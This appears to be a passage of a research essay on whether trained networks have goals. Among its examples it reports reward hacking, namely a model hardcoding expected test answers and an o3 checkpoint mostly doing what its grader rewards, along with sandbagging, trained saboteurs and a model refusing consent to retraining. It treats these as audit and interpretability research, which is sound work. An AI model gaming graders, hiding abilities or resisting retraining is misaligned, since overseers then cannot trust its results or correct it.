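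This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but the models were different and the investigator often failed to use the evidence from its tools. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. Another tool, which steered models toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because models often confessed to faults they didn't have. So intervening on a model's activations can produce false evidence about its goals as well as true evidence.

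Probes can raise false alarms too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran, in which auditors had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. The auditors classified only one model correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the models that were hiding abilities, but they also flagged harmless models whose makers had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

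Audits have gone better when models don't hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

An audit can also fail because the model rarely shows the behavior it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of AuditBench's models had their supposed behaviors. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The paper's method, which looks for hidden behavior by fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven.

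Most of these audits measure whether someone can discover a behavior, which is different from identifying a goal. For example, one behavior in AuditBench is becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on, which a model could do without representing any outcome. Researchers also planted these behaviors with narrow training, so the behaviors may leave clearer traces than goals that develop over a long and varied training run.

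### Steering against grader awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, examines whether the model represents its grader during training, which could be a sign of a motive that nobody planted. Anthropic ran this analysis on another version of the model, so the results may not fully apply to the released one.

Anthropic read the activations with natural language autoencoders, which turn them into short written descriptions. In some coding environments, these descriptions often mentioned a grader even though the model's own text did not. Most only noted that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing actions to satisfy it. Both kinds became more common during training and occurred mainly in environments that Anthropic considered easy to exploit, where another model judged the work.

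The descriptions of a model's activations can be wrong or misleading. In one test conversation, the model calmly refused to consent to retraining and wrote that it would not resort to sabotage, but the descriptions at the same point included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against taking that phrase as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and could have evoked the idea of sabotage without the model adopting it. Anthropic found no serious resistance or sabotage in the model's behavior.

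Anthropic therefore tested whether the grader representations affected what the model did. It recorded activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and for three longer versions, which added that the assistant was in training and would be graded, or that it was exploiting a model that judged its work. The differences between these activations gave three directions associated with grader awareness. Anthropic then steered the model away from each direction, weakly enough that the quality of its writing hardly declined.

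The steered model less often described minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior in these environments also fell, most of all when Anthropic suppressed the most specific direction, the one about exploiting a judge through style. The content of its solutions and its approach to the problems changed much less. Anthropic also saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior.

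Grader awareness passes the second test because changing it changed the model's behavior. Arghal and colleagues did not show this for their decoded map. The fall in reward also fits the idea that training had reinforced these habits because graders scored them highly.

But knowing about a grader is a belief, and the experiment doesn't show what goal the model has. Suppose a student writes more neatly when she knows that an essay will be graded. If we could make her forget about the grade, and her handwriting got worse, we would know that the belief had mattered, but not whether she wanted a good grade or had only learned to write neatly in exams. Similarly, the model might have the goal of getting the grader's approval, or it might have learned a heuristic such as "mention the instructions when someone is grading".

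Højmark and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations because they changed what models believed the grader rewards. A model that only follows a fixed rule for graded work would not switch from loops to comprehensions when the grader's preference changes. The equivalent experiment on activations would replace the preference that the model attributes to its grader with a different one. If the model then found suitable ways to satisfy the new preference, including ways that training had never rewarded, its representation of the grader's wishes would pass the fourth test. Anthropic suggests the simpler experiment of steering the model toward grader awareness to see whether it exploits its tasks more.

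Anthropic found little grader awareness when employees used the model for real coding work, so it rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness went down only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must also have been encouraging the habits.

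## One goal, several drives or a set of context-dependent rules

A network's choices may come from one operative goal, several drives toward different outcomes, or only a set of rules for different situations, and these can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic found that the habits it was studying in its model weakened but didn't disappear when it made the model less aware of graders, as one would expect if the habits had several causes.

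### A mouse with two drives

Suppose a mouse likes cheese and one corner of its cage. In each trial it goes left or right. In half the trials, the cheese and the corner are on the same side, and the mouse goes there 95% of the time. In the other half, they are on opposite sides, and the mouse goes to the cheese 70% of the time.

The score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows how much better a goal predicts these choices than random guessing does. Let the utility be +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. This function treats all trials alike, so its best prediction is the average rate at which the mouse reaches the cheese, (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825. With natural logarithms, the score for cheese is

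log 2 + 0.825 × log 0.825 + 0.175 × log 0.175 = 0.693 − 0.464 = 0.23.

The mouse reaches the corner in 95% of trials of the first kind and 30% of the second, or 62.5% overall. The same calculation gives the corner a score of 0.693 − 0.662 = 0.03.

Now let the utility be a weighted sum, with weight c for the cheese and k for the corner. When both are on the same side, the log-odds of going there are 2(c + k). When they are on opposite sides, the log-odds of going to the cheese are 2(c − k). To match the mouse's behavior, we need

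2(c + k) = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and 2(c − k) = log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85,

which gives c = 0.95 and k = 0.52. The sum predicts both percentages exactly. It scores 0.693 − 0.199 = 0.495 on the first kind of trial and 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 on the second, for an average of 0.29.

| Utility function | Score on all trials | Score when cheese and corner are always on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.23 | 0.49 |
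| Corner | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Weighted sum | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The sum's small advantage per trial over cheese alone adds up to 5.9 over 100 trials, which favors the sum by more than 300 to 1. If the experimenter had only run trials with the cheese and the corner on the same side, all three functions would have scored the same, because only c + k affects the mouse's choices in those trials. The corner would have looked as good an explanation as the cheese, though it has little more than half the cheese's influence.

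### Weighing drives or taking turns

Under the behavioral criterion, the mouse has one goal, in which the corner counts 55% as much as the cheese. But a mouse that follows only one drive in each trial could behave the same way. It would follow the cheese drive in 72% of trials and the corner drive in 28%, and go the wrong way 5% of the time. When the cheese and the corner are on the same side, it would go there in 95% of trials. When they are on opposite sides, it would go to the cheese in 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 70% of trials. Running more of these trials would not distinguish the two mice, unless the second one tended to keep the same drive for several trials in a row.

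An intervention could distinguish them. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese whichever way it goes, and the mouse knows this. The mouse that weighs its drives now considers only the corner. Its log-odds of going there are 2 × 0.52, so it does so 74% of the time. The mouse that takes turns goes to the corner 95% of the time when it is following its corner drive and half of the time otherwise, or about 63% overall. If it instead switches to its corner drive whenever its choice doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, it goes to the corner 95% of the time.

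Under the counterfactual criterion, the mouse that weighs its drives has two goals, since guaranteeing either outcome changes how often it goes in each direction. An experimenter who recorded only its usual choice could miss both goals, because when the cheese and the corner are on the same side, the mouse still usually goes there if one of them is guaranteed. Similarly, Alice still donates if she is sure of one of the benefits.

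Under the mechanistic criterion, the answer depends on the network's internal variables. The mouse that weighs its drives might have two variables that both influence every choice. The mouse that alternates between them might have a single variable for its current target, usually the location of the cheese, and a researcher who edited that variable would find one goal at a time.

### Drives that switch with the context

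Drives can also switch in a regular way. Suppose the cheese and the corner are always on opposite sides, and a mouse goes to the cheese 95% of the time by day and to the corner 95% of the time by night. If half the trials are at night, it reaches each one half the time. The cheese, the corner and any fixed weighted sum of the two all score 0 as goals, although the mouse's behavior is far from random.

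We can always restore a single goal by adding the context to the utility function, because we can give each context its own utilities. For example, the goal "cheese by day and the corner by night" scores 0.49. But the function then explains less. "The mouse wants cheese" predicts what the mouse will do at dusk, while a function with separate entries for day and night doesn't, unless we add an assumption about dusk.

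A penalty for complexity helps to decide whether the extra entry is justified. If describing the switch takes 15 more bits, and each trial supplies 0.49 / log 2 = 0.71 bits of evidence for it, the evidence for the more complicated goal outweighs its added length after about 21 trials. But if the mouse needs a new entry for every situation it meets, the description grows as fast as the data, and the evidence never outweighs the added length.

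The counterfactual criterion gives a different answer for each context. Guaranteeing the cheese changes the mouse's behavior by day but not at night. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention allows for this because it specifies the settings in which an agent intends an outcome. The switch between contexts can also mislead a researcher who examines the network's internals. If she edited the represented location of the cheese only at night, she would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the mouse never uses it.

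### The maze-solving network

The best-known study of such a mixture in a real network, by Mini and colleagues, is three years old. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Evan Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a network trained on a navigation task could learn the wrong goal if the target was always in a similar place. Langosco and colleagues built such a task, with cheese in a maze as the target, and trained 15 networks on it. The cheese was always in a top-right region of the maze, and the size of that region differed between networks. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 3.5-million-weight network trained with a five-by-five region.

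They ran it in thousands of new mazes with the cheese outside that region, and kept 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then used three distances to predict where it would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The shorter these distances were, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Using all three, they predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly, with nearly two-fifths fewer errors than if they had always guessed "cheese".

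Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and pursues different ones depending on the maze. The results are clear evidence of more than one drive, but weaker evidence that context switches them on and off. Two drives with fixed weights would also make the mouse's choices predictable. Later rewards count for less in this kind of training, so a mouse with fixed drives should prefer nearby cheese. Cheese near the corner would partly satisfy both drives.

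The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is harder to explain this way. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square, and cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. An agent that cared only about getting the cheese soon would ignore how close it looked. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

The evidence for this is modest. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and this distance correlates strongly with the number of steps. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, including the main one, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect in the opposite direction in another. They were more cautious about its influence than about that of the number of steps.

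Patching the 11 grids of activations that track the cheese often changed the mouse's choice at the fork. The results were less clear in a broader check across all the open squares in 30 mazes. Replacing the grids' values with values from another maze changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% on average when the other maze's cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the grids carried only the cheese's location.

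Editing the grids only partly redirected the mouse. Mini and colleagues measured this by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would make each move along the direct path to a target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest targets. Moving the cheese itself to a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

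They also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this difference, the "cheese vector", made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two drives are at least partly separate.

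These edits seem to change the network's information about the cheese rather than how much the mouse wants it. In most of the mazes examined, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Editing the grids also seems to change where the network represents the cheese to be, but not how strongly it is attracted to cheese. This is good evidence that the cheese's location helps steer the mouse, but nobody found a part of the network that sets how much weight the cheese gets relative to the corner.

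### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, also helped develop shard theory, an account of how learning from reward produces values. According to this theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the kind of situation where it occurred. For example, a child who gets juice after reaching for a pouch becomes more likely to reach for juice when a pouch is in sight. Over time, these learned influences grow into "shards", each of which is active in certain contexts and makes the learner more likely to choose plans that lead to a certain outcome.

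When several shards are active, they compete. The juice shard adds weight to plans that the person expects to end in juice, another might add weight to plans that please a parent, and the person follows the plan with the most weight overall. The theory falls between goal realism and the view that behavior comes purely from a collection of heuristics. A shard steers the person toward an outcome and can use their knowledge of the world to find a way to it, but no single utility function governs every choice.

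Shard theory fits the maze network fairly well, since training rewarded the mouse for approaching cheese and for heading to the top right. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any behavior. If a drive's strength may depend on any feature of the situation, one can explain any choice by saying that the right drive was active. Even sympathetic readers have asked for a mathematical version and for predictions that could turn out false. A useful version would have to predict, from a network's training, which contexts will activate which drives.

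Brown and Young have done something close to this for simpler agents. They describe an agent by a few numbers for how much it values features such as shapes and colors, and simulate how training would change those numbers. This predicted the agents' choices well, even after kinds of training that weren't used to fit the method. Shape usually mattered more than color. If the second training object shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new object's other feature. As a result, reversing the order of training could change what an agent preferred.

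This supports the idea that drives come from an agent's history of reward, but not the idea that context activates them, since a single fixed score for each object was enough to predict most of these agents' choices. However, all of the tests used similar mazes, so they were unlikely to reveal a drive that depended on the surroundings.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Language models act in far more varied contexts than a maze. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that these models still have coherent values. The researchers asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing each pair from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

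They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit above y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

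This function fitted larger models better. The larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

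Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues took all this as evidence that models have value systems that increasingly guide what they do.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised doubts about such preferences because they can depend on how a question is presented. They gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the format, for example by reversing a scale that ran from "very important" to "not at all important". The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the same survey. They also report that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings don't replicate when a model is allowed to say that it is indifferent.

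The survey result is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem, because rating something on a scale differs from choosing between two outcomes, and they had balanced the order of their options. The point about indifference is more serious, because forcing a choice can make a very slight leaning look like a firm preference. A ranking of slight leanings, even one without cycles, is weak evidence of what a model would work to bring about.

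Evidence suggests that models' preferences are broadly stable but vary in detail. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these with the choices they made when asked the bare question. Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between tasks, 10% of comparisons between paraphrases of the question, and 5% of comparisons between levels of randomness in its answers.

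They also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Nuclear war, for example, was bad in every kind of text. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest, and the average difference between any two conditions was about 1.55 times.

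Some of the choices that changed matter for safety. In six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none under the other conditions.

This resembles the mouse that wants cheese by day and the corner by night. One could again describe the behavior as serving a single goal, perhaps "choose whatever suits this kind of text". Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. If the model is only writing what a Reddit user might say, its choice reveals no more about its own goals than a villain's speech does about a novelist's. Asking the bare question doesn't avoid this problem, because Trhlik and colleagues found that it produced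 its own distinctive pattern of answers, and there is no good reason to treat those as the model's real preferences.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence in another way. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one relevant feature. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model that prefers one version to a given statement should also prefer a better version to that statement, so a model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

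On average, the models passed 59.5% of cases. They could nearly always tell which of two versions was better, so misunderstanding the order doesn't explain their failures. Bigger models weren't consistently better. Without step-by-step reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and its smaller Mini version 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%, though it made another model, GLM-4.5, less consistent.

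A single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, even though most of the models' preferences moved in the right direction overall. A model can also pass by giving the same answer for all seven versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its cases showed a significant trend. So in at least 22% of cases it passed without clearly responding to the improvements.

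These findings are compatible with the very low rate of circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Three outcomes picked at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them easily. Ajayi and colleagues made versions that differed only slightly, and small inconsistencies are more likely to reverse a close choice. As philosophers have argued about people, it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and the real test is whether it predicts new ones.

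Some recent evidence points to stable preferences. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open models' preferences about flights, restaurants and products. Each model's preferences stayed stable when the wording and order of the options changed, although different models disagreed substantially. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined 30 models' choices between earlier and later rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Stability therefore seems to need measuring for each model and each kind of choice.

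Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't show which goal drives a model's behavior, because nearly all of these experiments record what the model says it would choose, and the painting question only elicits another answer in text. To find out whether a preference drives behavior, researchers would have to give the model a task in which it could bring about the preferred outcome.

### Competence without a single procedure

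Goal reductionists think that what looks like one goal may be many learned rules, and there is good evidence that some abilities work like this. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models do simple arithmetic. It found that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. The models relied on these neurons rather than on a general procedure, such as carrying digits, or a memorized table of answers.

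In the problem 47 + 38, for example, one neuron might favor answers in the eighties and another might favor answers that end in 5. Neither can solve the problem alone, but only 85 satisfies both. Nikankin and colleagues also found that switching off the neurons for particular patterns hurt the models' accuracy most on the problems where those patterns applied, so these rules were contributing to the answers.

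This study shows that reliable success on a task is weak evidence for a single unified mechanism behind it. The cheese drive in the maze network might likewise consist of many rules such as "if there is cheese up and to the right, prefer up at this kind of fork". However, the study's models are small and old by current standards, and arithmetic is a poor guide to goals because a sum has one right answer and nothing gets in the way of reaching it. A system could also use heuristics to pursue a goal, as a shopper who wants to save money uses tricks for comparing prices.

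### Tests that separate a goal from heuristics

A goal can be pursued by different means, so one way to distinguish it from heuristics is to give the network a new means to the same end. Suppose a mouse has always walked to its cheese, and an experimenter adds a lever that brings the cheese to it. If the mouse has learned elsewhere what levers do, and it pulls this one when the path is long, then a rule for walking toward cheese can't explain its behavior. The experimenter must first check that the mouse understands the lever, because a mouse that doesn't pull it may just not have realized that it could.

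Another test is to put an obstacle in the agent's way. An agent whose goal is the cheese should look for another route when a door closes, and return to its route after being moved to another part of the maze. Simple rules can also recover from some obstacles. A robot that follows the left-hand wall will get around many barriers, and even random wandering eventually finds another way through. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the agent recovers faster than such rules would. An obstacle that forces the agent to move away from the cheese first also helps, because the rule "get closer to the cheese" fails there.

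A third test is whether the behavior stops once the outcome is secure. This is related to outcome devaluation, which makes the outcome worthless instead of guaranteeing it. The language model that kept picking up keys after the door was gone failed a test of this kind for the goal of opening the door. So did the CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall, if its goal was to reach the end of the level. But an agent with a goal may also continue because it isn't certain that the outcome is secure, or because its goal is to get as much cheese as possible. And an agent that follows heuristics can pass the test if training gave it a rule such as "stop after eating".

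The evidence about the maze network, for example, is incomplete. The network passed part of the first test by reaching the cheese in mazes it had never seen, but it always got there by walking. Mini and colleagues calculated which way the mouse would go from every square of a maze. In their examples, it headed for the cheese from nearby squares and toward the top right from most others, so it would probably recover if someone moved it a short distance. Nobody could apply the third test, because the game ended as soon as the mouse reached the cheese.

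Several test results together can give strong evidence of a goal, even if no single result is decisive. Suppose an agent with the goal would pass each test with probability 0.8, and an agent with only a set of heuristics would pass with probability 0.3. One pass favors the goal by less than 3 to 1. Three passes favor it by 0.8³ / 0.3³, or about 19 to 1, if the tests are independent. They often won't be, since heuristics learned in varied training may help with all three. Researchers get the best evidence from tests that look as different as possible from the training and from one another.

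If there are several drives, experimenters also need to run the tests for each one separately. Once the two-drive mouse has the cheese, it will head for the corner. An experimenter who considered only the cheese would see the mouse keep running after getting it, and might mistake the second drive for a habit.

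## Comparing behavior with the intended objective when no single goal is found

Developers still need to know whether a network will do what they intended, even if they can't tell whether it has one goal, several drives or only heuristics. How they define "the wrong goal" determines what they can find out.

### Behavioral and mechanistic definitions of inner misalignment

Inner misalignment occurs when a neural network learns the wrong goal even though the reward was suitable. Richard Ngo defines it in two ways in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). Behaviorally, a network is misaligned in this way if it acts competently but undesirably in a new situation, and the original reward function would give that behavior a low score. Mechanistically, it is misaligned in this way if its internal representations of outcomes affect how it values its options, and the outcomes it values for their own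 sake match people's preferences poorly.

Developers can check the behavioral definition by putting a network in a new situation and scoring what it does, though they have to decide what counts as competent. Langosco and colleagues counted behavior as competent if a goal predicted it better than a fixed rule did, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. They calculated this only for a small grid, where a policy had learned to reach one square. When the target moved, a policy that kept going to the old square and a policy that went to the new one each had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized its route and got lost when it started elsewhere had a probability of about 7%. Developers can then tell the two competent policies apart by their reward, since only one of them reaches the target.

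The result of this comparison applies only to the situations tested. For example, two mice that both run to the corner of a maze may behave differently once a wall blocks that corner.

The mechanistic definition would also let researchers predict behavior in untried situations, but only after they had found the variable and shown that it steers the network. The definition awkwardly implies that a network without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, however much harm it does. If goal reductionists are right, that would be true of every network.

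Under the counterfactual criterion, a network has the wrong goal if its behavior adapts to bring about something other than the intended outcome. Experimenters can check this without examining the network's internals, but the results mainly support predictions about how it will behave under changes like the ones they tested.

### Regret

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the intended objective, whatever the policy's own goal is. In a given situation,

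regret = highest expected utility any policy could get − expected utility of this policy,

where the intended objective supplies the utility. In CoinRun, let the coin be worth 1 and suppose that a perfect player would always get it. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained then had an average regret of about 0.41 on levels with misplaced coins, and their baseline of random rightward moves had about 0.45.

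Regret can be calculated without knowing the agent's goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent fell short. An agent that wants the coin but keeps falling into lava may have the same regret as one that runs past the coin. Calculating regret for a suspected proxy goal as well can help distinguish these cases. If an agent has high regret for "get the coin" and almost none for "reach the right-hand end", incompetence is a poor explanation for its failure to get the coin.

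Averaging regret can also obscure the problem. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended objective call for different actions in only 1% of training situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy then has an average regret of at most 0.01, which is small enough that training can leave it uncorrected. If the proxy and the objective call for different actions in 90% of situations after deployment, with a regret of 0.8 each time, the average rises to 0.72.

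*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore recommends training against an adversary that looks for the situations with the highest regret, which doesn't require anyone to think of the proxy in advance. If the policy can see the whole situation, and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, it is within ε of the best policy in every situation the adversary could have chosen.

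Practical versions of this method are less reliable. In a maze task where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training taught the mouse to seek the cheese only when it was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. The regret-based methods succeeded when it was elsewhere in 1% of them. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from the highest score observed, and high scores were rare.

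Measuring regret also requires scoring behavior by the intended objective. This is easy when the objective is to reach the cheese, but much harder when it is honesty or helpfulness. If developers use a grader's scores instead, a reward-seeking model can appear to have almost no regret.

### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to recover the network's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and measure how far this function is from the intended one. Subtracting one function's numbers from the other's would be misleading, because two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still favor the same behavior.

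Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, address this with a distance called EPIC. It treats R and R′ as equivalent if

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, λ is a positive number, γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one, and Φ can assign any number to each state. For example, the Φ terms might add a bonus when a mouse approaches the cheese and subtract it when the mouse retreats. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

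EPIC first removes any such bonuses from both functions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the resulting functions over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Suppose an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the developers value them at 2, 1 and 0. If reward depends only on the state reached and all three states count equally, the distances are as follows.

| Recovered values of A, B, C | Correlation with 2, 1, 0 | EPIC distance |
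|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 |

The first row only changes the scale. The second keeps the developers' ranking but not their attitude to risk. The developers would exchange B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were above 50%, but an agent with the recovered values would do so only if it were above 95%. The third row is based on an example from Gleave and colleagues. While A is available, the agent goes there and appears to share the developers' values. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the developers rank lowest.

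*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik et al., 2023) argues that a small EPIC distance can still allow a large loss relative to what is at stake in a particular environment. STARC distances take into account how the environment works. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, developers can use EPIC without knowing how the deployment environment works.

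Both distances compare two reward functions, but a trained network only gives us a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that researchers can't recover a reward function from a policy without assuming something about how the network plans. For the chess grandmaster in their example, the EPIC distance between her goal and winning would be 0 if we assume she wants to win and 1 if we assume she wants to lose, even though her moves are the same.

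A recovered function may also be accurate only for the kinds of steps used to fit it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned functions on other steps too, where their values can be wrong. But leaving those steps out can hide errors that matter. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one except near a single spot, where it gave too much reward. The distance between the two functions was at most 0.017 when measured on steps from a random or an expert policy, which rarely or never went near that spot. It was 0.397 on a mixture of the two policies, and agents trained on the false reward did badly.

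Gleave and colleagues suggest that when the true reward function is unavailable, researchers could compare reward functions learned by different methods and put more trust in larger clusters of similar ones. This would be reasonable for networks too, unless all the methods make the same mistaken assumption about planning.

### Why similar representations don't settle the matter

Similar representations may not mean that a network's goal is close to the intended one. This matters for researchers working under the mechanistic criterion if they compare representations directly instead of using reward functions. For example, they might find that a network's activation patterns for the coin and for the end of the level are nearly the same, even though pursuing one is not close to pursuing the other.

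Cosine similarity measures how similarly a network stores two things, not how later layers use them. It is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the coin pattern is (1, 0) and the end-of-level pattern is (0.9, 0.44), which gives a similarity of about 0.9. If the network's moves depend only on the second number, strengthening the end-of-level pattern changes them but strengthening the coin pattern does not. Patterns with a similarity of 0 can also steer a network equally, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do if its moves depend on the sum of the two numbers.

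A better test is to change each representation while holding the other fixed and see which change affects the agent's actions. If the agent responds to changes in its representation of the coin but not of the end of the level, the coin representation is driving its behavior. If it responds to both, it may have two drives. If it responds to neither, the researchers may have edited the wrong activations, or the network may have another copy of the information. They should also check that editing one representation hasn't altered the other.

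Mini and colleagues came closest to this when they changed the cheese and corner vectors in the maze network separately and then together. They made the corner vector by comparing a maze with an altered copy whose top-right open square was higher up. The test is incomplete because each vector worked in only one direction.

### If there is no goal to compare

If goal reductionists are right, developers can still compare behavior with the intended objective across many contexts. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a mouse in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and putting the cheese in 122 different places. It then colors each square by how well the mouse did when the cheese was there. The map shows which cheese positions the mouse fails on, and it is equally useful whether the mouse has one goal, two drives or many heuristics.

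If developers test a network in 3,000 situations picked at random from those it will face and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.1% of all such situations. But this estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of situations, and a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high if the failures are serious.

Without an identified goal, evaluators lose a reason to expect any particular behavior in a new situation. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere. We could predict this from the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin. To predict it from a record of the agent's successes in the rightmost 20%, we would also need an assumption about how its heuristics carry over to the rest of the level.

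Reductionists can make such assumptions. Mini and colleagues predicted most of the maze network's choices from three distances, without saying what the mouse wanted. But a pattern fitted to mazes may not hold in a building with lifts, whereas a mouse that wanted cheese and understood lifts would use one if it led to the cheese. This advantage depends on identifying the right goal. Someone who watched the original CoinRun agent in training and concluded that it wanted the coin would have made a wrong prediction with more confidence than the evidence justified.

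### Verdicts on three networks

We can roughly compare candidate goals for the late o3 checkpoint by looking at behavior on the promise task in the two copies that Højmark and colleagues trained with opposite beliefs about the grader. "Do what the grader rewards" predicts 87% of one copy's choices and 91% of the other's, or 89% on average. "Always be honest" predicts 52%, "always finish the task" 48%, and "do what OpenAI's leadership prefers" 11%. This compares only four candidates on one task, so it can't establish a goal for the model as a whole.

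The conclusions about mechanism are the least complete. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's value estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible, but the actor chose the moves, so this is only indirect evidence of what drove the agent's behavior. For o3, the evidence comes from training beliefs into the model, which doesn't identify the variable that steers its behavior.

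In the table, "differs" means that the operative goal differs from the intended objective. The reductionist's row compares behavior alone.

| | CoinRun agent | Maze network | Late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
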